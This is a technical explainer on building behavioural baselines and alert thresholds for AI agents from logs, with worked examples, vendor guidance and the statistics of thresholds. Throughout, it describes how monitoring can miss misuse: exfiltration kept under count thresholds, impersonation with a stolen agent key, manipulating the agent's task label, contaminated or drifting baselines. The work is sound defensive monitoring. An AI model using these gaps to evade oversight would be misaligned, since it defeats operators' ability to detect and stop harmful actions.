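# Behavioural baselines for AI agents: setting alert thresholds from logs, and what goes wrong when the logs are unrepresentative

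## What a behavioural baseline is and how it produces alerts

A behavioural baseline is a description of what a system normally does, drawn from records of its past activity. Security teams have used baselines since the 1980s to detect computer misuse. They compare new activity with the baseline, and a large enough difference raises an alert for a person to investigate. Operators now apply the same technique to AI agents, here meaning language models that carry out tasks over several steps by calling tools such as a database, a mail account or a command shell. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies, recommends that operators detect anomalies "using rules or behavioural baselines" and let the result trigger an alert or pause the agent.

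### From a trace to an alert

A session is one run of an agent on one task, from the request to the end, and a trace is the ordered record of a session. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, defines a trace as a sequence of tool calls, each consisting of a tool's name and the arguments the agent passed to it, followed by a final reply in ordinary language. Operators usually want a log that also includes the user's messages, the tools' results and the time of each step. The Australian Signals Directorate would add the agent's reasoning and its use of memory.

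Suppose a shop runs a customer-support agent, and a customer writes that a parcel has not arrived. The agent looks up the sender's address in the customer database, opens the customer's profile, the order and a few earlier complaints, queries the carrier's system, and sends a reply. The trace lists each call with its arguments and results. It may run to many pages, and nobody can compare thousands of traces by eye, so the operator reduces each session to a score that measures how far it departs from normal.

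The simplest score is a count. Let the shop log how many customer records the agent reads in each session, and let past sessions average about 10 with a standard deviation of 2 (the standard deviation measures how widely the counts spread around their average). A common convention puts the threshold three standard deviations above the mean:

threshold = 10 + 3 × 2 = 16

A session that reads more than 16 records raises an alert. A session that reads 25 is (25 − 10) / 2 = 7.5 standard deviations above the mean, so it raises one. The baseline consists of the mean and the standard deviation, and both come from the log, so anything odd about the log moves the threshold. The procedure in the next section covers how an operator picks the metric and the multiple of three.

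A score reflects only what the operator chose to count. If someone tricks the support agent into emailing a stranger's home address to an outside account, the agent may read only 12 records in that session, giving a score one standard deviation above the mean. This triggers no alert, even though the score is calculated correctly and there may be nothing wrong with the log.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

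Detectors make two kinds of mistake, and the table below shows the terms for them. Its figures are invented and describe a month in which the support agent ran 10,000 sessions. Of these, 100 were bad, meaning that the agent did something its operator would have wanted to stop.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate sessions | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
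| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The 99 legitimate sessions that raised an alert are false positives, and the false positive rate is their share of all legitimate sessions, 99 / 9,900, or 1%. The 20 bad sessions that raised no alert are false negatives. Recall is the share of bad sessions that raised an alert, here 80%. Precision is the share of alerts that concern a bad session, here 80 / 179, or about 45%, so a reviewer who checks the alerts finds nothing wrong in more than half of them. The base rate is the share of all sessions that are bad, 1% in this month. Precision drops as the base rate drops, even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

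An operator seldom knows all the numbers in such a table. Reviewing the alerts fills in the left-hand column, which is enough to calculate precision. Calculating recall also requires an estimate of the missed sessions, and the 20 here are among 9,821 that nobody had a reason to open.

The figures so far all assume a single threshold. Raising it can reduce false alarms but can also increase misses. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad session above a randomly chosen legitimate one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose three bad sessions read 12, 18 and 40 records, and four legitimate ones read 8, 9, 11 and 13. The bad session has the higher count in eleven of the twelve possible pairs,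 so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. A threshold of 16 catches two of the three bad sessions and a threshold of 50 catches none, but the AUROC is the same in both cases. A high AUROC therefore means that a good threshold may exist, but it doesn't show whether the threshold set from the log is a good one.

### Where the idea comes from

The method is several decades older than language models. *A Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter on intrusion detection, begins its timeline with James P. Anderson, who argued in a 1980 technical report that audit records, the entries a computer keeps of its users' actions, could reveal misuse. Dorothy Denning developed this idea into a general design in *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, usually cited in its 1987 journal version. Her model keeps a profile of each user's past activity, compares every new audit record with the appropriate profile, updates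 the profile when necessary, and reports anomalies. The design does not depend on a particular computer or kind of attack, and most later systems of this sort, including those for agents, keep its outline.

Denning profiled people, while *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) profiled programs. Its method is the closest precursor of today's profiles of tool calls. A running program uses system calls to ask the operating system for services, such as opening or reading a file. Forrest and colleagues recorded which calls followed which within a short sliding window in normal runs and stored these pairs. They then counted the pairs in a new run that were not among those stored.

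Their worked example uses a normal run of eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. For each call, they record the calls one, two and three places after it. A new run is identical except that its fourth call is open instead of mmap. That change produces four pairs that never occurred in the normal run. For a run of length L and a lookahead of k, the number of pairs to check is k(L − (k + 1)/2), which is 18 for L = 8 and k = 3. The score is therefore 4/18, or 22%. The same procedure works on an agent's trace, with tool calls in place of system calls.

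For the mail program sendmail, the team built the store from 112 test messages written to exercise as many normal variations as they could think of. The messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct entries at a window of six, and almost no new patterns appeared after about the first 3,000 calls. When the team checked other programs against the sendmail store, roughly 5% to 32% of the pairs were unfamiliar. Attacks were much harder to tell from normal running. In one attack, 4.1% of the pairs were unfamiliar, and in another, which abused an old mail alias, only 0.3% were.

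Forrest and colleagues reported these scores without choosing a threshold, but noted that a real system would need one. Choosing one is difficult because any threshold low enough to catch the alias attack also raises an alert for a forwarding loop, which scored 1.8% at the same window. In a forwarding loop, two accounts keep sending messages back and forth. This can slow the machines involved, but it is a configuration error and not an attack. More generally, they wrote that an operator who defines normal too narrowly gets many false positives, while one who defines it too broadly tolerates some of the activity that the definition should expose.

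They also worried about where a log of normal behaviour should come from. Artificial messages can cover rare cases that a few weeks of real mail would miss, but real mail shows what a site actually does. They expected some mix of the two to work best, and in the follow-up paper, *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) collected normal behaviour both ways. Anyone building a baseline for an agent faces the same choice between test runs and the production log.

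### Learned baselines and written rules

The alternative to learning what is normal is to write down what the system may do. A rule for the support agent might allow it to open only records that belong to the customer who wrote in. Slides by SRI, the research institute that built one of the first intrusion-detection systems for the US Navy, include an even simpler rule that raises an alarm after more than three failed logins. Before the 1996 work on system calls, other researchers had used a formal language to specify which calls and parameters a privileged program was allowed to use. Forrest and colleagues avoided writing such specifications by tracing normal runs.

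A written rule does not depend on logs, so it applies from an agent's first session and an unusual month of data cannot shift it. However, someone has to foresee the violation. The rule about the customer's own records would stop the agent from reading another customer's file, but not from issuing forty refunds to the same customer. A learned baseline for refunds per session might flag those refunds even if nobody had anticipated them, but it also flags many things that are merely rare. An alert from a baseline indicates only that behaviour is unusual, so a person still has to decide whether it is a problem.

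People disagree about how far rules can cover agents. Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics* (2026), a white paper from a company that sells behavioural detection, argues that agents take so many different paths through a task that rules for expected sequences become incomplete and hard to maintain. The argument is fair for those rules but much weaker against rules about outcomes, such as a ban on deleting audit logs, which apply whatever path the agent took. Exabeam's own product combines learned baselines with rules that can fire immediately, and SRI's early system also combined statistical profiles with a rulebase.

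### Why agents are harder to profile than people or programs

Forrest and colleagues explained that their profiles stayed stable because most program code does not change and system calls occur at fixed places within it. An agent's actions are not determined by fixed code in this way. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that identical prompts may lead to different actions because language model output is partly random and because the model's context and surroundings change.

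To measure the size of the effect, Yagubyan gave 19 office tasks to six models, ten times each. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation had to come from the model. To compare two runs, he counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from 1. For example, if one run searches, reads and replies, and another searches, reads twice and replies, their similarity is 0.75. Tool-name similarity averaged 0.87 over all tasks and models. The average for tool arguments, measured as the overlap between the values passed at the same step, was only 0.69.

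Exabeam's statement that two executions of one workflow may produce "completely different sequences of actions" therefore overstates how much runs usually differ, at least on short tasks with clear instructions. However, the tasks tested mostly took two or three tool calls, and longer tasks leave more room for runs to diverge. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are also no longer current.

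The order in which an agent calls tools is more stable than the arguments it passes to them, which favours methods like the one from 1996. Yet much of the harm an agent can do lies in the arguments, since a search for one customer and a search for every customer in a city may call the same tool. The shop's count of records varies with the arguments because it depends on how broadly the agent words its query. Yagubyan found that varying arguments did not predict failure at the task, and took most of the variation to be harmless rewording, but harmless variation can still cause false alarms in a detector.

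People give agents underspecified goals, which adds to the variation in their behaviour. In Yagubyan's set, the overlap in arguments was 0.52 for deliberately vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", and 0.72 for the rest. An agent may also start sub-agents whose actions the operator may not be able to follow.

An agent's habits also change when operators swap the model behind it or give it a new tool, but it keeps the same name in the logs. In Yagubyan's test of six models, GPT-4.1 used an average of 1.6 distinct tool sequences over ten runs of a task, while Llama 3.3 averaged 3.3. A baseline built from GPT-4.1's tool sequences would probably flag a good deal of Llama's ordinary work. Forrest and colleagues had a milder form of this problem with sendmail, and built a separate database for each version and configuration they tried.

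Many agents also do not last long enough to have a history. Exabeam says its product usually needs about 14 days of activity to establish a baseline for a user or agent, and up to 28 for some rules, while an agent created for a single task may exist for only hours or days and end before the rules that depend on a baseline can fire. Pooling the sessions of all agents with the same model, tools and job could help; SRI's slides already listed group profiles as a possible remedy for the weaknesses of individual ones. Pooling requires the log to identify which agent acted. But Exabeam reports that agents often work under a person's login or a shared service account, and that one agent may appear under several credentials, so its actions look like those of unrelated users.

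### Two faults in a log

All these difficulties make it likely that a log is unrepresentative, meaning that its mix of tasks, tools, users, models or times differs from that of the sessions being monitored. Suppose the shop takes its baseline from a month when the support agent was also merging duplicate accounts, and sessions averaged 30 records with a standard deviation of 10. The threshold becomes 60. Once the merging ends and the agent returns to its usual 10 records per session, it could read 50 records it should not read without raising an alert. If the baseline instead comes from a quiet month and the threshold is 16, the merging work sets off alerts all day, though every session is legitimate.

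Contamination is a separate fault, in which the log contains bad sessions and the baseline counts them as normal. The shop's log may come from the right agent, tools and season and still include sessions from an employee who has been using the agent all along to copy customers' details. For insiders who misuse their access, according to SRI's slides, "abuse is 'normal'". Matching the log more closely to current work would fix the merging problem but not this one, because the employee's sessions would appear in the newer log too. Someone has to find the bad sessions and remove them, or use a method that tolerates some of them.

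## From agent logs to an alert threshold, step by step

Operators introduce or avoid both faults when they set up the baseline. The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies covers the first steps, identity and logging, in some detail, but baselines only briefly. It gives no baseline period, metric or threshold, and no policy for recalibrating the threshold from newer or better matched logs. It also doesn't explain when an operator should prefer a rule to a baseline.

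Most of the specific advice comes from vendor documentation, especially the Agentic AI Lens from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a collection of 150 recommended practices. AWS's *Appendix A* lists each practice with a risk rating. Vendors know their own tools, but they also benefit when people use them. When they recommend a number, they usually give a reason but no data.

### Giving the agent its own identity

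The log has to record which agent took each action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates, keeping a registry of approved agents, and regularly comparing the registry with the agents actually running. AWS also recommends separate permissions for agents and people. The shop therefore gives its support agent its own account, so that customer records read by employees aren't included in the agent's count.

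Older agents may not fit this scheme. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents their own identities and audit logs, but Graewer (2026) warns in a post on Microsoft's community forum, *Detecting AI agents and non-human identities in Microsoft Sentinel*, that "classic" agents remain a blind spot.

Activity under an agent's separate identity may also come from someone else. Someone who steals the support agent's key can read eight records at a time under its name, and each session looks normal. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that detection models tuned to normal behaviour may not detect an impersonator until a confirmed anomaly appears.

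### What to log

OpenTelemetry is an open standard that gives log fields common names, so that tools from different makers can read them. It records each operation as a span, an entry with a start time, an end time and a set of fields. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the agent's whole run, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers individual tool calls. The table lists the fields that matter most for a baseline.

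| Field | In the log by default? | What the shop uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier and version | Yes, when available | Keeping agents and releases apart |
| Conversation identifier | Yes, when available | Joining tool calls into a session |
| Model requested and model that answered | Yes, when available | Noticing a change of model |
| Tool name | Yes | Counting calls to each tool |
| Error type | Yes, if the call fails | Spotting repeated failures |
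| Tokens used | Yes | Spotting loops |
| Tool arguments | Only if the operator opts in | Seeing whose records the agent requested and where it sent mail |
| Tool results | Only if the operator opts in | Counting the records returned |
| System instructions (the agent's standing prompt) | Only if the operator opts in | Noticing a change of prompt |

With the default fields, the shop can see that the agent called the customer database four times, but not which customers it looked up or how many records came back, so the shop cannot calculate the score used so far. Tool calls have no separate fields for data volumes and destinations, so the shop has to work them out from the arguments and results. The logs include these only if someone turned them on before the baseline period began.

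The defaults are reasonable because arguments, results and prompts often contain personal data and take up a lot of space. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text of prompts and replies separately, with its own access controls, and keeping only a reference to it in the trace. The shop could also have its database tool log the number of records it returned, which reveals nothing about any customer. NabaOS's *Anomaly Detection*, the documentation of a detector built into a system for running agents, describes another compromise. The detector stores a hash of each file path, a fixed-length code computed from the path. This is enough to recognise whether the agent has used a path before, but a reviewer sees only a category such as "system configuration".

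Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, also vendor documentation, says operators must capture the full text of prompts and responses before the service will monitor an agent.

The Australian Signals Directorate asks for tool results to be logged in a form people can read, and for every change to an agent's identity or privileges to be recorded. It also recommends running agents where they can't write to the logs, since a baseline is of little use if the agent can edit the data behind it. It acknowledges that long reasoning chains make logs large and repetitive, and suggests storage-efficient methods without naming any.

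The OpenTelemetry conventions for agents are still in "Development" status, so field names may change. Existing logging libraries keep using the older version by default, so two agents in one company may log the same action under different names. An operator who upgrades the library halfway through the baseline period could mistake the new names for new behaviour.

### Grouping sessions and choosing metrics

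AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends a separate baseline for each agent, because a threshold suited to a coding agent will produce false alarms or misses on a support agent. It suggests tracking commit rates and commands executed for a coding agent, and outbound email volume and cross-customer retrievals for a support agent. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* adds more general metrics, including the number of reasoning steps, how often the agent picks each tool, and how often it hands a case to a person.

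A baseline for each agent may still be too coarse, because one agent can do several kinds of work. Suppose three quarters of the support agent's sessions are delivery queries, which read 9 records on average, and one quarter are refunds, which read 13. Within each group the standard deviation is 1. Pooled together, the sessions have the mean of 10 and standard deviation of 2 that gave the threshold of 16:

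mean = 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 13 = 10

variance = 1 + 0.75 × (9 − 10)² + 0.25 × (13 − 10)² = 4, so the standard deviation is 2

Most of the pooled spread comes from the difference between the two kinds of work. Calculated separately for each kind, a threshold of three standard deviations above the mean is 12 records for delivery queries and 16 for refunds. A delivery session that reads 15 records is six standard deviations above its group's mean but raises no alert under the pooled threshold.

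Splitting the sessions leaves fewer in each group from which to estimate a threshold (the next section covers how many are enough). The shop also needs a reliable label for the type of task, such as the category that a customer picks on the contact form. A label that the agent chooses is riskier, because someone who manipulates the agent could get it to choose the category with the highest threshold.

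For the support agent, the shop chooses five metrics: records read per session, records read that belong to anyone other than the customer who wrote in, emails sent to anyone other than that customer, tokens per session, and tool calls per hour. The second and third are close to written rules, because they are normally zero or close to it. They would catch the earlier case where someone tricked the agent into emailing a stranger's address to an outside account. A list of familiar email domains probably would not catch it, because the shop's customers use all the large mail providers.

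If the agent passes refunds to a second agent, the traffic between them also needs a baseline. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* suggests tracking message rates, response times, the error rate for each pair of agents, and changes in which agents communicate.

### Fixing the baseline period

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends collecting two to four weeks of operational data before setting a threshold. AWS's reason is that detectors built on too little history raise false alarms, and people then stop trusting them. That is plausible, and the range is close to the 14 to 28 days that Exabeam's product needs. But AWS gives no data to support the range, such as false alarm rates at one week and at four, or an example of an agent whose behaviour settled down within two to four weeks. AWS repeats the range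 in its advice on behaviour, again without data.

The lens recommends CloudWatch anomaly detection, a service that learns the expected range of a metric and raises an alarm when values leave it. According to AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection*, the model trains on up to two weeks of data and can start with less, so a shop that collects four weeks of logs gets a model trained on at most two of them. AWS's operations blog adds that the service cannot model one-time events such as Black Friday, when a shop's support agent is likely to behave least like its baseline.

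NabaOS waits only 24 hours before it automatically starts alerting. Until then, a new agent is in "learning mode", in which the detector records activity but raises no alerts. The documentation's reasoning is that most agents follow daily patterns, so a full day shows when an agent checks mail or runs its evening digest. NabaOS gives no data for this either, and the argument covers only daily patterns. If the shop creates its agent on a Sunday morning, the baseline won't include a full weekday. The documentation lists attacks during learning mode among the things the detector misses, and says false positives are "inevitable" in the first few days afterwards.

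At the other end of the range, Microsoft describes behavioural baselines in Sentinel, its security monitoring product, that look back up to six months. They cover users and other entities in general and weren't designed for AI agents. According to the product reference, each type of activity has its own lookback period, and this is worth copying. The shop could use a few weeks for the number of records read, which every session adds to, and several months for account merges, which are rare.

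The length of the period matters less if the period was unusual. AWS asks for a "representative observation period" and, in its advice on groups of agents, for data from "normal operation", but it doesn't explain in either place how an operator would check this. The shop can list the conditions while the log was running: the model, the prompt version, the tools, the kinds of request, and any sales or holidays. It can then compare that list with what it expects in the weeks ahead. If the log includes the month of account merging and the merging is over, the shop can leave those days out, because CloudWatch lets operators exclude chosen periods from training. It should keep them if the merging will resume next quarter. A later section covers how to find individual bad sessions in an otherwise ordinary month.

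### Computing the baseline and setting thresholds

For each group and metric, the shop calculates the mean and standard deviation over the baseline period. For cost measures such as tokens per session, AWS recommends a warning at two standard deviations from normal and a critical alert at three. The shop uses the same levels for record counts. Delivery queries then raise a warning above 11 records and a critical alert above 12. For refunds, the thresholds are 15 and 16. No data supports the two-level scheme, although two standard deviations is also the default width of CloudWatch's anomaly detection band, according to AWS's instructions for creating alarms.

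The same AWS guidance also suggests fixed multiples for particular failures, and NabaOS uses multiples throughout. The table applies them to a support agent that averages 20,000 tokens per session, with a standard deviation of 5,000, and 70 tool calls per hour. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the usual unit of billing.)

| Measure | Alert level | Source | For the support agent |
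|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per session | 2 and 3 standard deviations above the mean | AWS | 30,000 and 35,000 tokens |
| Tokens in a reasoning loop | 5 times the session average | AWS | 100,000 tokens |
| Tool calls | 3 times the baseline rate | AWS | 210 calls per hour |
| Stored memory | Twofold growth in an hour | AWS | Depends on the memory in use |
| Cost of a workflow with several agents | 2 times the historical average | AWS | Applies only if it works with other agents |
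| Tool calls per hour | Over 3, 6 and 9 times the average (medium, high, critical) | NabaOS | 210, 420 and 630 calls |

AWS's two kinds of token threshold are far apart. A session that uses 60,000 tokens is eight standard deviations above the mean and raises a critical alert, but it is still well below the level for a reasoning loop. Both thresholds can be sensible. The multiple used for reasoning loops is meant to catch an agent that is stuck and running up a bill, and AWS describes its starting values only as "reasonable". But a multiple ignores how much a metric normally varies, and is a poor choice for metrics where small departures matter. For example, three times the average number of records would be 30, and an agent could copy many customers' details before reaching that threshold.

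NabaOS compares the tool calls in the current hour with a rolling hourly average, which works poorly for agents that run only during office hours. If the average includes idle hours, an agent that works steadily for eight hours a day runs at exactly three times its average in every working hour. Any slightly busier hour then raises an alert. The same level of activity at three in the morning, when the agent should be idle, scores no higher than it would during the day. CloudWatch avoids this by modelling hourly, daily and weekly patterns.

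A short learning period and thresholds set as multiples of the baseline can together halt an agent that is working normally. Suppose the agent makes 20 tool calls per hour on its first day, a quiet Sunday, and 190 in the first hour of Monday, a normal working day. Monday's rate is 9.5 times the baseline, which NabaOS classes as critical, and its documentation lists halting execution as the response. The agent would then stop answering customers.

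NabaOS also raises an alert, without using a multiple, the first time an agent uses a tool, file path or network domain. The severity is fixed in advance: low for a new tool, medium for a new domain and high for a file that holds credentials. The detector then adds the resource to the known set, whether or not anyone has checked the first use, so a second visit to the same bad domain raises no alert of this kind.

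Microsoft's *Create custom analytics rules for agent anomaly detection*, also vendor guidance, argues that built-in rules can cover only known threats, so each organisation has to write its own queries for what is unusual among its agents. Its examples are an agent that makes calls outside its normal hours, one whose token use jumps, and one that opens a data source it has never queried. Operators define a baseline for each agent identity and adjust the thresholds by testing them on real data. Microsoft rates the effort as medium and doesn't recommend a baseline period or threshold multiple. This avoids false precision but gives a small organisation little to start from.

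### Having a language model review the outliers

Google's agent security system adds a second check between the threshold and the alert. A lightweight statistical pass scans all sessions and flags unusual ones, and a language model then reads those in depth, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (September 2026). If a case needs closer examination, a third layer analyses the individual tool calls and their parameters. The product was in private preview at the time.

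In Google's example, a user asks an inventory agent to list items 100 at a time, and the agent calls the same tool with successive offsets until it has returned the whole catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit policy. The statistical pass flags the session for its volume and repetition, and the language model identifies the pattern as systematic scraping. The system then reports a finding of critical severity with a probability of 95%. That figure is the system's own estimate for one example and does not show how often such findings are right. Neither Google's overview nor the news report gives an error rate for any of the layers.

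Using a language model as a second reader could help the shop a good deal with false alarms. The messages, unlike the record count, would show that a session with 14 records concerned a customer with a complicated order history. The model helps much less with misses, because it examines only the sessions that the first pass flags. Google Cloud presents this selection as a way to balance coverage against cost. If the first pass scored only the number of records, the session with the stranger's emailed address would never reach the model. The first-pass threshold can be fairly low, since a false alarm there uses a model call rather than a person's time.

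The analysis runs outside the agent's live path, so it adds no delay but cannot stop the action that caused the finding. Operators can set thresholds on severity and probability to block later tool calls.

### Running the alerts silently

Before anyone is on call for the new alerts, the shop should run them for a while and send the results only to a file. Microsoft also advises testing thresholds on real data. Vendors offer parts of such a trial. Help Net Security quotes a Google engineer saying that users will be able to check custom rules against past traffic. According to AWS's *Create Anomaly Detection Alarm*, CloudWatch can graph its band before the operator creates the alarm, if a model for the metric already exists. However, AWS's instructions for agent costs go straight from collecting the baseline to configuring the detectors. NabaOS's learning mode also runs without sending alerts,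 but it doesn't show the operator which alerts the finished baseline would have raised.

The trial should use sessions that did not go into the baseline. At 10,000 sessions a month, the shop will have about 4,700 of these after two weeks. Suppose 140 of them would have raised a critical alert, or ten a day, and the team can review only five a day. Before raising the threshold to reduce that number, the team should read the 140 sessions. It might find that 90 involve business customers with dozens of orders each. Giving those customers their own group would remove most of the false alarms without changing the threshold for everyone else. Operators learn little from a silent run about the sessions that alerts miss, so they also need the seeded tests described in a later section.

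The trial also helps the shop decide what each alert should do. AWS recommends sending performance problems to automated investigation, unusual behaviour to a person, and anything relevant to security to immediate escalation. For serious cases, it recommends automatic containment, in which the system saves the agent's memory and open sessions, withdraws its credentials, and notifies the workflows that depend on it. More than one person must then approve the agent's return. A false positive that triggers containment does far more harm than wasting a reviewer's time, because the shop's customers get no answers until two people agree to restore the agent. The shop might therefore reserve containment for emails to outsiders and send high record counts to a queue.

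### What should trigger recalibration

A baseline starts to age as soon as the operator computes it. AWS recommends rolling updates, with weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. It gives no data for these intervals, and a calendar alone would miss sudden changes. AWS also wants operators to trace changes in behaviour to updates of the configuration or the model, or to shifts in the requests. Together with the agencies' advice and the way the logs work, this suggests that an operator should recalibrate, or at least check the thresholds, in these cases:

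- The provider updates the model, or the operator replaces it.
- Someone edits the agent's prompt or configuration.
- The agent gains or loses a tool or a permission. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends expanding an agent's access in phases, so a cautious operator will meet this case several times in the first months.
- The mix of requests changes, for example because of a product recall, a sale or a new group of customers.
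- Another agent starts to send work to this one, or to receive work from it.
- The logging library or its field names change, so that the same behaviour produces different numbers.

A change of model is easy to miss because the provider may move a general model name to a newer version while the shop keeps requesting the same name. If the provider reports which model answered, the shop can find the switch in that log field. AWS's *Accelerating agentic AI innovation with Unified Operations* also recommends scheduled "canary" evaluations, which run a fixed set of test requests to detect changes caused by model updates. The shop could send the same 50 invented customer messages through a test copy of the agent every night. If the average number of records jumps from 10 to 14 overnight, a change in customer behaviour can't be the cause, because the messages were the same.

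Rolling updates may let a baseline absorb gradual change without ever raising an alert. Suppose the number of records per session grows by 5% a week. In the first week the average rises by only half a record, a quarter of the pooled standard deviation, but after half a year it is about 36. Had the shop kept the original threshold of 16, about half of all sessions would have been raising alerts by the tenth week. The shop can keep a dated copy of the first baseline, compare each new one with it, and require a person to approve any large cumulative shift. AWS asks for updates that reflect legitimate change while staying sensitive to real anomalies, but does not explain how to distinguish the two automatically.

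After any of these changes, the old baseline no longer fits and the logs for a new one do not exist yet. If the shop follows AWS's advice, this gap lasts at least two weeks, so an agent that gets a new model or tool every month would spend about half its time without a baseline that fits. The written rules, such as the ban on opening other customers' records, still apply during the gap. The shop can restart the silent run on the first day and have a person read a sample of sessions until the new thresholds are ready.

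## What the statistics say about thresholds set from limited logs

A new threshold isn't ready until the log has enough sessions to set it. Statistical theory gives a fairly exact figure for how many are needed when the log is clean, meaning it contains no bad sessions, and the agent's work has not changed since it was recorded. These conditions are favourable, so the figures below are minimums. The next section covers logs that contain bad sessions.

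### How far the true rate can be from the target

Suppose the shop wants 1% of legitimate sessions to raise an alert and has a log of 1,000 sessions. It sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. A new session is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 ranks among the logged ones, so its chance of scoring above the threshold is 10/1,001, just under 1%.

That 1% is an average over all the logs the shop might have collected. The shop has only one log, and the threshold from it has a false positive rate of its own. To see how far this rate can be from 1%, replace each score with its tail probability, the share of all legitimate sessions that would score higher. If the scores vary continuously, their tail probabilities follow a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, whatever the metric. The tenth-highest score has the tenth-smallest tail probability, which is the true false positive rate of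 the threshold. It is at most p exactly when at least ten of the 1,000 tail probabilities are at most p. For a threshold at the k-th highest of n scores, this gives a binomial sum:

P(true rate ≤ p) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

The sum is the cumulative form of a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the same result for outlier detectors. With 1,000 sessions and a 1% target, the distribution is Beta(10, 991), and its middle 90% runs from about 0.5% to 1.6%. The table shows this range for logs of other sizes, including 4,700 sessions, which is two weeks at the shop.

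| Sessions in the log | True rate for a 1% target | True rate for a 0.1% target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% to 3.0% | No such threshold |
| 1,000 | 0.54% to 1.57% | 0.005% to 0.30% |
| 4,700 | 0.77% to 1.25% | 0.03% to 0.16% |
| 10,000 | 0.84% to 1.17% | 0.05% to 0.16% |

A log of 100 sessions is too small to support a target false positive rate of 0.1%, because even a threshold set at the highest score in the log has an average false positive rate of about 1%.

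The reliability of a threshold depends mostly on how many log sessions score above it. Bates and colleagues note that the relative spread of the true rate is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα), where n is the number of log sessions and α is the target rate. Ten expected sessions above the threshold give a relative spread of about 32%, and 100 give 10%. The popular tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) calls 1,000 calibration points sufficient for most purposes. That is reasonable for a target error rate of 10%, where the middle 90% of true rates would run from about 8.5% to 11.6%. Alert thresholds usually aim for much lower rates, at which 1,000 sessions give a much larger relative spread.

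The same calculation applies to each group of sessions that has its own threshold. A quarter of the shop's sessions are refunds, so two weeks of logs contain about 1,200 of them. That is enough for a 1% target but not for a 0.1% target. A group with only 100 sessions should probably share a threshold with a similar group or use written rules instead.

Staffing depends on the number of alerts rather than the rate. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derived the exact distribution of the number of errors in a batch of new cases. This distribution depends only on the target error rate, the log size and the batch size. For a log of 1,000 sessions and a 1% target, the next 10,000 legitimate sessions should produce about 100 false alarms on average, but a count anywhere from about 50 to 160 is unremarkable.

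### Guaranteeing a rate

An operator who needs protection against an unlucky log can set a threshold that keeps the false positive rate below a limit with a chosen confidence, not just on average. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, connects split conformal prediction to tolerance regions, which statisticians have studied since the 1940s. A tolerance region contains at least a chosen share of the population with at least a chosen confidence. To be 95% confident that the true false positive rate is no more than 1%, the shop must set its threshold at the fifth-highest of 1,000 scores instead of the tenth. This lowers the average false positive rate to 0.5%, but the higher threshold misses more bad sessions.

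For very low rates, the log has to be much longer. Let the shop put the threshold at the highest score in the log. The true rate is above p only if none of the n sessions fell in the top fraction p, which has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident of a rate no higher than 1 in 10,000:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 29,956

This is about 30,000 sessions, or three months of the shop's work. Two weeks of logs support a guarantee of only about 1 in 1,570. A threshold set at the highest score also depends entirely on one session, which may have been unusual. Using the fifth-highest score avoids this but requires about 92,000 sessions.

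### Exchangeable sessions

All these results assume that the old and new legitimate sessions are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this assumption. The distribution can have any shape.

Conformal p-values rest on the same assumption. In the case of an alert score, the p-value of a new session is

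p = (1 + number of log sessions scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

If four of 1,000 log sessions score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 5/1,001, or about 0.5%. Alerting at p ≤ 1% is the same as setting the threshold at the tenth-highest log score. Unlike a score threshold, a p-value has the same meaning for any score, whether it counts tokens or records or comes from a complicated machine-learning model.

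Bates and colleagues point out that these p-values are valid only on average over logs, so they may not be valid for the one log a company has. They developed corrections that hold for every threshold at once with a chosen confidence. For 1,000 log sessions and 90% confidence, a p-value of about 0.025 becomes about 0.038. One correction raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046, so with it a log of that size could never support an alert at the 0.1% level.

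Errors from relying on one log also add up when an operator combines many sessions. If the log happens to contain few high scores, all the new sessions look slightly too high. Suppose the shop uses Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, to test whether the next 3,000 sessions are normal as a group. With a log of 1,000 sessions, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so about 20% of the time, according to a large-sample result by Bates and colleagues. For the unluckiest tenth of logs, the false alarm rate is at least 72%.

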